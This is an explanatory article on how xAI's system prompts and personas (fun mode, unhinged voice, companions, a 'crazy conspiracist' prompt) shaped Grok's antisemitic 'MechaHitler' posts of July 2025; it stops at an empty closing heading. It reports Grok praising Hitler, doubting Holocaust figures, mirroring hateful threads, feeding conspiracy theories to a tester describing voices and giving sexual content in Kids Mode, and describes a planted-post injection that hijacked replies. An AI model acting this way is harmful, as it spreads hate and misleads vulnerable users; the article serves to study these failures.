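# Grok's irreverent personas and the antisemitic posts of July 2025

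## Grok, its public reply bot and the instructions that shape it

On 8 July 2025 the chatbot Grok, replying publicly to users on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic insinuations about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler", a name from the 1992 video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. Two days earlier its maker, Elon Musk's company xAI, had instructed it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. xAI suspended the public replies on the evening of 8 July and apologised at the end of the week. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length xAI's explanation that a software update had put outdated instructions back into use for 16 hours, and that these had led the bot to echo users' extremist posts. A few days before xAI gave this explanation, Solomon Messing, who studies social media at New York University,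 told Engadget for *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that he thought a change in the model's training was a more likely cause than its instructions.

Grok is a large language model with a chat service built around it. Such a model is trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the likely next word, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and the company released Grok that November as a cheekier and less guarded alternative to existing chatbots. X's help page still advertises the assistant's "rebellious streak" and lists *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* as one of its inspirations. In March 2025 xAI took over X, so by July one owner controlled the model, the bot and the platform where the bot posted. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026; the company became SpaceXAI that July and SpaceX Super Intelligence in October.

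The model behind the July posts was Grok 3, released in February 2025. It is easily confused with Grok 4 because the posts appeared just a day before xAI presented the new model. CBS News' *Musk unveils Grok 4 update* reported that the presentation was a livestream late on 9 July. Czopek (2025) notes in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had planned the launch before the scandal. In *Grok 4*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) also attributes the posts to the older model.

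People can use Grok through a private chat or a public reply bot. The private chat is available on Grok's website, in its apps and behind an icon in X, and the answer goes to the person who asked. The reply bot is the @grok account on X, which users have been able to tag in posts and replies since 7 March 2025, according to heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*. Its answer appears underneath, where anyone reading the conversation can see it. xAI can stop one without stopping the other, as it did on the evening of 8 July 2025, when it froze the @grok account while the private chat kept working, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

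The difference matters because the reply bot mostly enters conversations that other people have started. For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 requests to the bot, with its replies, from the first twelve weeks of the service. Users made 79.8% of the requests in existing threads, and the median request came about five hours after the thread began. Slightly more than half of the requests were for information or to have a claim checked, while a tenth were jokes or otherwise playful. Politics was the most common topic, at 38%. So although Grok is advertised as humorous, people who tag it typically want facts, often about something that others are already arguing over.

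Other participants then see the answer without having asked for it, though there are usually few of them. The median reply in the same study drew 44 views and no likes. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers 182,707 public threads from March to early October 2025 and reports a mean of 38.8 likes per Grok reply, against 54.5 for replies by people. Its sampling may favour busy conversations, so the two studies are not exactly comparable, but a mean that far above a median of zero is what one would expect if most replies go almost unread and a few spread very widely.

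Unlike a private chat, a public thread may also include posts from several people, some of them hostile to one another, and users often ask the bot to settle their disputes. Migliarini and colleagues describe a user who asked Grok which of three Nigerian presidential candidates it would choose on competence and credibility. Grok picked Peter Obi, and another user then made a remark about enemies of the nation.

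People kept using the bot after the scandal. *Fact-check?* (2026) drew a 10% sample of the requests to @grok in January and February 2026 that contained one of four phrases, such as "is this true", and recovered Grok's replies to 36,053 of them, about three quarters of the sample. This implies nearly half a million such requests in two months, not counting those worded differently.

### How one reply comes about

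When a user writes "@grok is this true?" under a stranger's post, xAI's software first assembles a text for the model to continue. Most of that text comes from people other than the user.

The system prompt comes first. This is the operator's standing set of instructions, which the software places before the user's message each time the model answers. The model carries no memory of it from one reply to the next; it works from whatever wording arrives with the present request. Since May 2025 xAI has posted a version of Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025), a post on a Chinese developers' site, reproduces the prompts as they stood on 16 May. The reply bot had its own, much shorter than the one for the private chat. It called for balance and neutrality, told the model to be "extremely skeptical"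 of mainstream authority and media, and capped the answer at 750 characters. (By July, Czopek found, replies often ran to fewer than 450.)

This published prompt is a copy and may differ from the one in use. xAI updated it by hand, and Willison pointed out that it had never included the lines the company later blamed for the July posts. The GitHub page is therefore useful, but it shows only what xAI chose to post there, not everything the model received.

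The next part is the thread context, the earlier posts in the conversation, which the software passes to the model along with the request. The model needs them to know what "this" refers to in a question like "is this true?" In the May 2025 version, the prompt had two blanks, one for the user's question and one for an "analysis" of the post that an earlier step had prepared. xAI told the model to treat the findings in that analysis as a first internet search and added, "The results are NOT your beliefs." That line seems clearly meant to make the model report on other people's claims without adopting them, since those claims are part of the same text from which it writes its answer.

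Search results can also expose Grok to text written by strangers. X's help page describes searching public posts and the web as optional, for questions that call for it. In February 2025, however, Grok 3 on X apparently looked up relevant posts for every response, according to Willison (2026). The same collected notes on xAI include a demonstration of the danger, in which a user named Fabian Stelzer published a post containing a nonsense word and an instruction to write a haiku. Anyone who then used the nonsense word in a question to Grok received a haiku advertising an AI product. Stelzer did this without access to xAI's systems, by writing a post that the search would find.

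The user's request comes last in the assembled text, and the model then generates its answer. The parts are labeled, and training teaches a model to give the operator's instructions more weight than a stranger's, but the model receives them all as one continuous text. No mechanical barrier inside the model prevents a sentence in the thread from influencing the reply the way a sentence in the system prompt does.

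An output filter can check a finished answer before it is published and block it, whatever led the model to write it. Messing told Engadget that he would at least have run a hate-speech detector on the model's output. It is unclear whether xAI had one in early July. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes a statement from the evening of 8 July, in which the company said that since learning of the posts it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". This suggests that any earlier check was missing or too weak, though xAI did not describe the mechanism in the statement.

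The reply then appears on X, a median of 2.68 minutes after the request, as measured by Bobek and colleagues. At that speed, and with thousands of requests a day, no editor can read each reply before it is posted.

### Where a persona enters

A persona is the character, tone and attitude that a model is made to present. The operator can write one into the system prompt, which makes it the default for every user. In the private chat, users can also choose one. The May 2025 prompt had a slot for a "custom_personality", followed by an instruction to apply the user's preferred style to every response. The reply bot's prompt had no such slot, but its users could still ask for a persona in their requests, and the model could also pick one up from a thread by matching the tone of the people in it.

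Migliarini and colleagues ran an automatic classifier over Grok's replies, which flagged 366 of them, or 0.09%, as toxic. Three annotators then read the flagged replies and found that the offensive language was seldom unprompted. Some users had asked Grok to play a character. One, for example, asked it to translate a message of condolence about floods in Nepal with curse words in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, and it did. Other users had sworn at the bot, and it had sworn back. The low rate is poor evidence about July, because the classifier found no "identity attack" in a period that includes 8 July, when the bot certainly posted some. The researchers warn that X may have removed the worst replies before they could collect them.

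Post-training is a deeper way to give a model a persona. A model's first and longest training is on raw text, which teaches it to imitate almost any kind of writing, including that of bigots. Post-training then shapes the model's tone, values and refusals by adjusting the numerical weights that determine its output. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or have it produce answers and reward the better ones, until it usually behaves as they want.

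A refusal occurs when a model declines a request because the result would be harmful. The model learns this tendency in post-training, and it can be strong for one wording of a request and weak for another. An operator can support it with a line in the system prompt or an output filter, but the model has no separate switch that turns off harmful answers.

An operator can change a persona far more easily by editing a few lines of the system prompt than by updating the model. The new wording applies from the next reply, and deleting it restores the old instructions just as fast. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, said in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), on the morning of 8 July, that a new prompt can alter a chatbot's behaviour quickly without a full update of the model. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism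 school, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how such systems respond.

Post-training requires data, computing time and a fresh round of testing, and it produces a new version of the model. The change affects every product that uses that version, including the private chat as well as the reply bot, and to undo it the operator has to restore the old weights or train again. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes training near the upper end of the scale, with reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, run on a cluster of 200,000 graphics processors. Most of that effort went into reasoning. Changing only the model's manner would take far less, but still much more than editing a prompt.

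Changing the prompt also has a limited effect on Grok's answers. The New York Times put the same questions to Grok under successive prompts in 2025, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises the results. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, but Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. The newspaper took this as a sign of how far Musk could steer the model by prompt, which seems right, since a prompt acts on dispositions formed in training and does not replace them.

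Prompts are easy to change, and old ones are easy to restore, even by accident. According to xAI, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July brought back a set of old instructions that the company no longer meant to use. The update changed code upstream of the reply bot, and by the next morning xAI's staff were looking at the resulting posts on X.

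## The irreverent modes xAI has offered

xAI introduced Grok on 3 November 2023. *Announcing Grok* (2023) promised that the chatbot would answer with "a bit of wit" and a rebellious streak, which X still advertises, like the flippant electronic guidebook in *The Hitchhiker's Guide*. It also promised that Grok would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". xAI presented the wit and the willingness to answer as one personality, though a chatbot's tone doesn't determine how many questions it refuses.

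Musk's motive was also political. In April 2023 he complained to the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be politically correct, and said he would build a rival called TruthGPT, which became Grok. He has argued that teaching an AI to be "woke" means teaching it to lie, and Czopek describes Grok as Musk's alternative to chatbots he considers left-leaning. xAI's announcement put the aim more mildly, saying the company wanted to build tools that people of all political views would find useful and to test this approach in public.

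*Elon Musk's Grok AI Bot Is Anti-Woke* (2023), an essay from the month of the launch, treats the dispute as one about characters. It describes "woke AI" as mostly an upbeat, unflappable assistant that declines to give strong opinions on divisive subjects, and Grok as a contrary character on top of much the same kind of model. Early use supported this reading, showing that xAI had changed the chatbot's manner much more than its opinions. Subscribers who got access in December 2023 found that Grok gave progressive answers on climate change, social justice and transgender identity. The researcher David Rozado gave it a political questionnaire and placed it slightly to the left of ChatGPT, and Musk promised to move it closer to neutral.

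Musk demonstrated Grok's irreverent style himself the day after the announcement. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s AI startup xAI unveils Grok, its first generative AI chatbot* describes the exchange, in which Grok gave a four-step recipe for cocaine that included getting a chemistry degree and setting up a "clandestine laboratory in a remote location". Grok then added that it was joking and that making the drug was illegal and dangerous. In effect, it declined with a joke where another chatbot would have lectured. This kind of irreverence is the easiest to defend, since the user learned nothing harmful.

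### Fun mode

Grok reached paying X subscribers in December 2023 with two styles, regular and fun. Fun mode, the edgier and more opinionated of the two, was the default, according to Vice's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Pushing Misinformation and Legitimizing Conspiracies*. Vice asked Grok in both modes whether Pizzagate, a debunked story about a child-trafficking ring in a Washington pizza restaurant, was real. Grok answered in fun mode that the truth was "probably somewhere in the middle", but in regular mode it replied that several organisations had debunked the story. In fun mode it also claimed there was some evidence that injured Gazans in videos were actors, while in regular mode it correctly said there was none.

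Even in regular mode, though, Grok invented an Israeli ceasefire in October 2023 and an American peace plan. A chatbot can also answer the same question differently each time, so a handful of exchanges cannot show how much of the difference came from the mode.

Better evidence comes from *Just Asking Questions* (2026), in which FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues tested seven chatbots between late October and mid-December 2024. They counted the small version of Grok-2 as two of the seven, once with fun mode and once without. They wrote 5 to 15 questions on each of nine conspiracy theories, phrased as a casually curious person might ask them, and sorted the answers into ten categories, such as correcting the theory with facts or presenting it as one of two equal sides.

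Without fun mode, Grok often corrected the theories but still lent them some credence. With fun mode on, it lent them credence more consistently, made light of them, and directed the user to websites that promote them. Asked whether Donald Trump had rigged the 2024 election, it joked that smoke could mean fire, or just someone burning toast, which suggested that the matter was open. The model and the questions were the same in both modes, so the persona is the obvious explanation for the difference.

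Even in fun mode, Grok did not present both sides when the researchers asked about a supposed Israeli role in the attacks of 11 September 2001. The chatbots in general gave particularly disapproving answers to a question suggesting that Jewish elites want white people to die out. The researchers infer that companies take special care that their products do not look racist.

So seven months before the July posts, Grok could be flippant and still resist at least one antisemitic claim. The evidence is modest, because the people sorting the answers agreed less on disapproval than on any other category, and the questions were scripted, with no follow-ups or hostile thread for the model to match. The July posts also came from a later model, Grok 3.

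xAI took the fun-mode switch out of the interface in December 2024, but as FitzGerald and colleagues note, a user could still type "activate fun mode" and get it. The button had gone, while the model could still play the part.

### Unhinged mode and the other voices

B&T's *Musk’s Grok Goes Off The Rails* reported that Musk had been talking about an "unhinged" mode for nearly a year before it arrived. In its FAQ, xAI promised replies that would be "objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive", like those of an amateur stand-up comic still learning the craft. The mode became one of several personalities in the voice feature that xAI added to Grok 3 in early 2025. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI screams louder than the competition* reported that premium subscribers could talk to an AI that swore, shouted and produced explicit sexual content, unlike its more restricted rivals.

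Users turned on "Unhinged" mode by selecting it from a list in the app's voice settings. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Urges You To Use Grok Unhinge Mode These Holidays* takes these directions from a post by the @grok account on 8 March 2025, which described the mode as "designed for wild, uncensored interactions". Users had been able to tag that account since the day before, so the model, not the company, may have written the description. Musk himself wrote that anyone who had not tried the mode was "missing out".

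Grok came to Tesla cars in July 2025, and drivers soon began posting clips of its unhinged mode on TikTok. One driver asked what it thought of people who dislike Teslas, and it replied with a string of insults. InsideEVs' *‘Ain’t No Way It Said That’* reports that it told them to "choke on a bag of rusty spark plugs" and describes the voice as showing no concern about racial slurs. Everyone in the car hears the persona, even if someone else chose it.

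Other voices had tamer names. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, lists "therapist" and "sexy" alongside "unhinged" in its guide to Grok. *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for families, reports that by January 2026 Grok also had conspiracy, argumentative and romantic modes, as well as story time and trivia for children.

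### Companions

xAI added companions in mid-July 2025, within a week of the posts praising Hitler. A companion is an animated character that talks with the user and keeps the same personality from one session to the next. The best known is Ani, a flirtatious anime woman who steers conversations towards sex. Users raise their "relationship level" by spending time with a companion and doing what it likes, and they unlock clothing for it by coming back day after day. The app also sends notifications that invite them to continue.

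Bad Rudy, a red panda, was the irreverent one. It insulted users and tried to recruit them into a gang that would spread chaos. In a 2023 review for The Verge, Elizabeth Lopatto had complained that Grok never aimed its aggression at the person asking, as a genuinely funny person would. Bad Rudy did, but xAI toned down the insults after users objected. xAI kept the character, along with a friendlier twin for younger users.

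In late February 2026 Grok had five companions: Ani, Valentine, Mika, Good Rudi and Bad Rudi (xAI had changed the spelling). xAI has since replaced the underlying model several times, and it is unclear whether all of these characters, or all the voices on the January list, were still available in late 2026.

### The persona prompts exposed in August 2025

In August 2025, Grok's website exposed the prompts behind several of these characters, including Ani, a doctor, a therapist, a comedian and a "crazy conspiracist". According to TipRanks' *Grok’s Various Role-Play Personalities Have Been Exposed Publicly*, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* first reported the exposure, and TechCrunch then confirmed it.

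xAI described the conspiracist as someone with a wild voice and a theory about everything, who spends a lot of time watching Infowars, a conspiracy-theory broadcaster, and on 4chan, an anonymous message board popular with extremists. The character sincerely believes it is right, though most people would call it a lunatic. xAI also told the model to keep the user engaged with follow-up questions. MediaPost's *xAI Developing 'Conspiracy Theorist' Companions, And More* quotes the comedian's prompt, in which xAI demanded in capital letters that the model be unhinged and come up with insane ideas, gave some crude sexual examples, and allowed whatever it took to surprise the user. The doctor and the therapist were to sound commanding and smart.

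xAI mostly described a character in these lines and left the content to the model. The lines that reporters quoted set no limit on which theories the conspiracist may hold. 404 Media gives a "secret global cabal" as an example of what the persona was to convince users of, and that idea has a long antisemitic history. In the reply bot's prompt of May 2025, by contrast, xAI had told the model that the findings put in front of it were not its beliefs. Here it told the model to believe.

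Social Media Today described the conspiracist as still in development, and MediaPost called the new characters prototypes. A conspiracy mode was available to users when Common Sense Media tested Grok that winter, though xAI may have changed the wording by then.

### What Common Sense Media found

The testers used the iPhone app, the website and the @grok account from November 2025 to January 2026. They set up free and paid accounts for users aged 13 to 17 and tried text, voice, images and companions with a setting called Kids Mode on and off. The website did not ask for an age. The app did, but a false birth date unlocked every mode. xAI's *Terms of Service* set the minimum age at 13 and require a parent's permission up to 17.

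When one tester described hearing voices, Grok responded with an elaborate theory about government surveillance through "smart drywall". It also endorsed claims that the moon landing was fake and that the September 11 attacks were an inside job, and it told a tester that friends were "just government plants". xAI had instructed its conspiracist persona to behave much like this. The persona works as entertainment only if the listener knows it is a performance, and someone who hears voices may not know that.

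In long conversations, Good Rudi, the only companion open to users who gave an age under 18, also began to answer in the voices of the adult companions and with sexual content, even in Kids Mode. In the press release issued with the results, Robbie Torney, who heads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, called Grok "among the worst we've seen" (Common Sense Media, 2026).

The assessment gives examples but no rates, and for many of them it is not clear which mode was on. The testers were also looking for failures. Their results are therefore much better evidence of what a teenager could get out of Grok than of what a typical teenager does get.

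Common Sense Media found that the public @grok account was still less guarded than the app six months after the account had called itself MechaHitler. It reinforced stereotypes more often, imitated accents, and was less definite that well-known hoaxes were hoaxes. A cautious company would presumably keep its boldest persona for private conversations.

### xAI's reasons, and how far they go

xAI's best argument is that other chatbots refuse too much, and FitzGerald and colleagues' results give it some support. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash met 36 of their questions with a stock reply that it could not help, or something very similar. It also did worst of the seven at correcting conspiracy theories and pointing to reliable sources. Someone who had heard a rumour and wanted to know whether it was true got nothing from it.

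But Perplexity, an AI search service, was the most consistent of the seven at correcting the theories and citing good sources, and it did so in a sober tone. The complaint about refusals is fair, but it is a weak reason for fun mode, because a company can cut needless refusals without making its chatbot irreverent.

A simple defence of the humour is that some people enjoy it. An adult who wants to hear a foul-mouthed comedian does little harm by listening to one, and xAI said from the start that it wanted to empower users within the law. The company also had a commercial interest, since the Grok 3 voice feature was for premium subscribers and full access to the companions costs money.

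Musk has long used irreverence as advertising. In August 2024 he called Grok the "most fun AI in the world" while promoting its loosely restricted image generator, which later got a "spicy" setting. *Elon Musk touts uncensored AI images on X’s chatbot* (Goldman, 2024) reported that others called it "reckless". It is hard to tell how many people want to keep using a rude chatbot after recording a TikTok clip of it.

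The more serious criticism is about accuracy. In fun mode, Grok became less clear about what was true, and a user who had asked only for jokes had no particular reason to expect that. If the persona had affected only the tone of its answers, people who disliked it could have ignored it.

### Chosen and default personas

Whether an irreverent persona is acceptable depends largely on who chose it and who has to hear it. A person who picks "unhinged" in the app has asked for abuse, usually hears it alone, and can switch it off. If the voice says something monstrous, the user at least knows that a setting is responsible. This is reasonable for adults, and Common Sense Media's objection to the voice modes is mostly that xAI does so little to confirm that users are adults.

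None of this applies to the default persona of a bot that posts in public. People reading a thread on X did not choose @grok's attitude, cannot change it, and may not know that xAI has given it one. Most people who tag the bot want facts, so readers have reason to take its answers seriously. The person it insults may not be part of the conversation.

Some cases fall in between. Fun mode was the default in 2023, but it ran in a private chat and users could turn it off. When a user on X asks @grok to play a character, one person chooses the persona and everyone else in the thread gets it too. An operator that allows this has to decide how far one user's taste may determine what others read.

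In July 2025, xAI instructed Grok's public reply bot not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The instruction applied by default, whether the user who tagged the bot wanted a provocative answer or the date of an event.

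## The instructions in force in July 2025, line by line

Two sets of instructions shaped the reply bot in the two days before xAI shut it down. xAI published one on Sunday 6 July 2025, which included permission to be "politically incorrect". The other took effect late on Monday through the code update, and xAI did not disclose it until 12 July. The two are easy to confuse because both mention political correctness.

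The table gives times in Pacific time, which xAI used in its own account.

| Date and time (Pacific, 2025) | Event | Wording public at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Published prompt tells the reply bot to be "extremely skeptical" | Yes |
| June | Musk accuses Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promises a fix | No new wording known |
| 4 July | Musk says xAI has "improved @Grok significantly" | No new wording known |
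| 6 July, 4:01 pm | xAI adds lines on media bias and "politically incorrect" claims | Yes |
| 7 July, about 11 pm | Code update adds deprecated instructions, including "maximally based" | No |
| 8 July, hour uncertain | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" line | Yes |
| 8 July, 3:13 pm | xAI disables the reply bot | No new wording |
| 11 July | xAI tells Grok to be more independent and to trust the mainstream media less | Apparently |
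| 15 July | The "politically incorrect" line is back | Yes |

The code update came about 31 hours after the Sunday edit, and xAI disabled the bot about 16 hours after that, at 6:13 pm New York time. The times of the update and the shutdown come from xAI's thread on X, which a Dutch page, *groks instructies*, reproduces.

The deprecated lines were not yet in force on Monday afternoon, so they cannot have caused anything the bot posted then. Both sets of instructions were probably in force on Tuesday morning, because xAI said the update "appended" the old instructions, which would have left the newer ones in place. Techdirt's *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X* describes xAI deleting the "politically incorrect" line as the trouble grew and then taking the bot offline, but does not give the time of the deletion.

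### From "skeptical" to "biased"

In the sceptical line of the May prompt, xAI went on to write that the model did "not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". The word "blindly" let the model accept a newspaper's report after weighing it. xAI also told the model to say when it was unsure. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* recounts that the company had just promised to publish its prompts from then on, after an unauthorised change led the bot to talk about "white genocide".

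This milder wording was still risky, because a model told to doubt authority may also dispute well-established facts. That same month, Grok wrote in a reply on X that it was "skeptical" of the accepted number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, because figures "can be manipulated for political narratives". The prompt also used the word "skeptical", though this may be a coincidence.

In June, Musk complained that Grok was still parroting legacy media. Grok's reply to a user had described right-wing political violence as the more common kind in recent years or, in The Decoder's version, as violence that "tends to be more deadly". Musk then promised a Grok that would rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and correct its errors.

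On 21 June he also asked X users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, meaning claims that were politically incorrect but true. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) lists the post. Musk was therefore using the phrase "politically incorrect" about training data 15 days before xAI put it in the published prompt. It is unclear whether xAI trained any model on the replies. If it did, Messing's suspicion that a change in training led to the July posts would be more plausible.

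On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly and said users should notice a difference when they asked it questions, as Czopek reports. xAI published the new lines two days later. Musk was either announcing them early or referring to a change that xAI never published.

### The lines published on 6 July

The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* dates the edit to 7:01 pm Eastern on Sunday, while Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Hansen of CivAI as dating it to Monday. The Verge's time is probably the better evidence because it is exact to the minute, but it is the time the text appeared on GitHub, and xAI may have started using the text earlier or later.

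In one addition, xAI told the model to carry out a deep analysis for questions about current events, subjective claims or statistics, and to find "diverse sources representing all parties". That is ordinary good practice. xAI then told the model to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and said it didn't need to repeat this to the user.

Read strictly, the assumption covers only opinion in the media, not factual reporting. But the model has to separate the two itself, and a newspaper's account of why political violence has risen, for example, contains both. The July wording required the model to assume that the opinions in such an article were slanted, which the May wording had not, and the reader had no way of knowing this. Hansen thought the new wording was more aggressive.

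xAI said nothing comparable here about posts on X, the other large source the bot drew on. It is unclear whether the May caution against adopting search findings as beliefs, or any other about users' posts, was still in force in July. The lines added on 6 July, at least, warned the model about journalists and not about the strangers in the thread.

The best-known addition was that the response should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were "well substantiated". Under the first half, the model should not withhold a claim merely because it would offend people. This is defensible, since a user who asks about differences in crime rates between groups should get the figures, even if they are uncomfortable to read.

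The effect of this instruction therefore depends on whether the model treats a claim as "well substantiated". A language model can produce apparent support for almost any claim, such as a reference to unnamed critics or a true fact followed by a false inference. Techdirt objects that whoever controls the prompt decides what counts as well substantiated. In practice xAI had less control than that suggests, because it supplied no standard of evidence for the model to apply in each reply.

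xAI also told the model never to mention these instructions unless directly asked. A similar line already stood in the private chat's prompt in May, so this was not a new attempt at secrecy.

### The deprecated lines

The old instructions that returned on Monday night were mostly about how to behave in a conversation. According to xAI's thread, they included the following:

- Mention any news, backstory or world event related to the post, and avoid obvious or simple reactions.
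- Be a "maximally based and truth seeking AI", with jokes where appropriate.
- "Tell it like it is" and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Be extremely sceptical, in the same words as the May prompt.
- Work out the tone, context and language of the post and "reflect that in your response".
- Reply "just like a human", keep it engaging and do not repeat what the post already contains.
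- Give no links or citations.
- When guessing, make that clear and give reasons.

The remaining lines required the model to answer in the language of the post and barred it from promising to do something for users, such as make a post. xAI later blamed the three lines about offending people, tone, and replying like a human.

"Based" is internet slang, especially common on the political right, that describes someone who says what they think without caring who disapproves. By adding "maximally," xAI asked for as much of that attitude as the model could produce. The word has no settled meaning beyond this, so the model had to infer the rest from how people use it online.

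The deprecated line, "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", sounds similar to the published line, but it is about people rather than claims, and it sets no conditions, while the published line requires evidence. A model following the deprecated line might take annoying politically correct people as a sign that its reply was good.

The instruction to reflect the post's tone is harmless in most threads. If someone asks a cheerful question about football, a cheerful answer is better than a solemn one. But the instruction also applies to hateful posts, since xAI made no exception for tones the bot should not copy. The instruction to be engaging and humanlike adds to the problem, because a person who joins in with a group sharing a cruel joke usually tells another one.

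Suppose a user writes a sneering post about immigrants and tags the bot. Under the published line, the model may say something unflattering about immigrants if it has good evidence, but under the deprecated lines it should match the post's sneering tone and add something new. A joke, a nickname or a sarcastic aside makes no claim that could be substantiated, so the published line's requirement for evidence does not apply to it.

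Combining the two sets of instructions weakened the safeguard further. xAI wanted offensive claims to be well supported, but it also told the model to leave out links and citations, so readers who doubted a claim had no source to check.

Some of the deprecated lines were sensible, and the one about guesses would have improved many replies. Some of the wording was also recent. The sceptical line had been in the reply bot's published prompt less than two months earlier. The May prompts that Volcengine reproduces also include one for a button on X that explains a post, and its instruction to avoid "stating the obvious or simple reactions" matches the deprecated text word for word. That prompt also called for "based insights", but it told the model to "remain objective" and to include only directly relevant background. The deprecated version put no such limit on being "based" and required related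 background. The two texts probably come from the same earlier version, though xAI has not said when it last used the deprecated set on purpose.

### What xAI published and what the bot received

Because the published prompt had never contained the line about offending people, Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, argued that xAI should update the GitHub copy automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. Automatic updates would have removed many of the differences between the published and deployed prompts, but they might still have missed this line. The deprecated lines entered through code upstream of the bot, so a tool that copied only the official prompt file would not have recorded them. A reliable record would have to include all the text that reaches the model.

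Grok may also have been running on the new wording before xAI published it on Sunday. Its replies about Jewish executives in Hollywood, which drew wide attention that weekend, came before the publication. One of them said that "critics substantiate" a claim about the executives' influence on films, an odd use of a verb that also appears in the new prompt, which asked for claims that were "well substantiated". One word is weak evidence, however, and the same weekend Grok also blamed cuts by Musk and Trump for deaths in the Texas floods, which Musk probably would not have wanted from an improved version. The Verge noted that xAI might have made other changes out of public view.

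Grok had several prompts. In May xAI published separate files for the private chat, its research mode, the button that explains posts and the reply bot. By July there were more for Grok 4. Deleting a sentence from one file does not remove it from the others, so a report that xAI had dropped or restored a line may be true of only some products.

This probably explains why accounts of mid-July conflict. The Decoder, following The New York Times, says the "politically incorrect" permission returned on 15 July. *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler*, published the same day, reported that xAI had briefly removed the permission and then restored it "in recent days". But BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* describes an update that seemed to remove the permission from Grok 4's prompt, along with a line about a "fantastic" dry sense of humour. Willison (2025) links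 to two changes that xAI made to separate files of Grok 4's instructions around that date.

An unofficial copy labelled *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025) contains the permission with a stricter condition. Politically incorrect claims now had to be well substantiated "with empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". The assumption of bias was also extended to "media and X users". If the copy is genuine, xAI had within a week fixed two weaknesses in the 6 July wording by specifying the kind of evidence it wanted and extending its distrust to posts on X. These changes were to Grok 4's prompt, and the reply bot may not have received them.

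The permission soon looked like a normal part of the product. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of detecting ideological steering in language models, reproduces a Grok 4 prompt that includes this permission with the looser condition. The researchers needed an unsteered Grok for comparison and used this prompt as their "neutral" baseline.

### How far the edits moved Grok's answers

The best test of what these edits did is the New York Times analysis "How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image" (September 2025). According to The Decoder, the reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its programming interface (API), adding the system prompts xAI had used at different times. They collected thousands of answers, according to the introduction to Here & Now's interview with Times reporter Kate Conger,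 *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with the May prompt would not answer "without neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, it replied that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. Several studies support Grok's statement in June that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier. The two answers could both be true, because one is about the number of incidents and the other is about deaths. But xAI had asked for well-substantiated claims, and it got a more confident answer that happened to suit Musk.

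heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that xAI's first update after the antisemitic posts moved Grok's answers markedly to the left. The timing fits the deletion of the "politically incorrect" line on 8 July. Asked about gender with that day's prompt, Grok answered that the number of genders was "potentially infinite". With the 11 July prompt, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and answered that there were two.

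Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had shifted to the right by 11 July, but the line permitting it to be politically incorrect apparently did not return until 15 July. xAI's other wording was therefore enough to cause the shift. On 11 July, that wording included an instruction not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". Telling a model which sources to discount may affect its opinions as much as permitting it to be "politically incorrect", and less visibly, though press coverage concentrated on the latter phrase.

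The Decoder says only that Grok still leaned left on social questions, while heise says its answers had become more left-wing. If heise is right, the edits meant to push Grok to the right had partly backfired.

The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which lacks these instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, and close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the public Grok's slant came mainly from the prompt rather than its training.

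When Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite theme of Musk's. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) describes a wider pattern in which Grok's answers shifted with whatever was frustrating Musk on X that day.

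The analysis is weaker evidence about the posts of 8 July because the reporters asked standard survey questions, with no hostile thread whose tone the model could copy. They also presumably used the prompts xAI had published, which did not include all the deprecated instructions in force that day.

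## What the bot posted, and to whom

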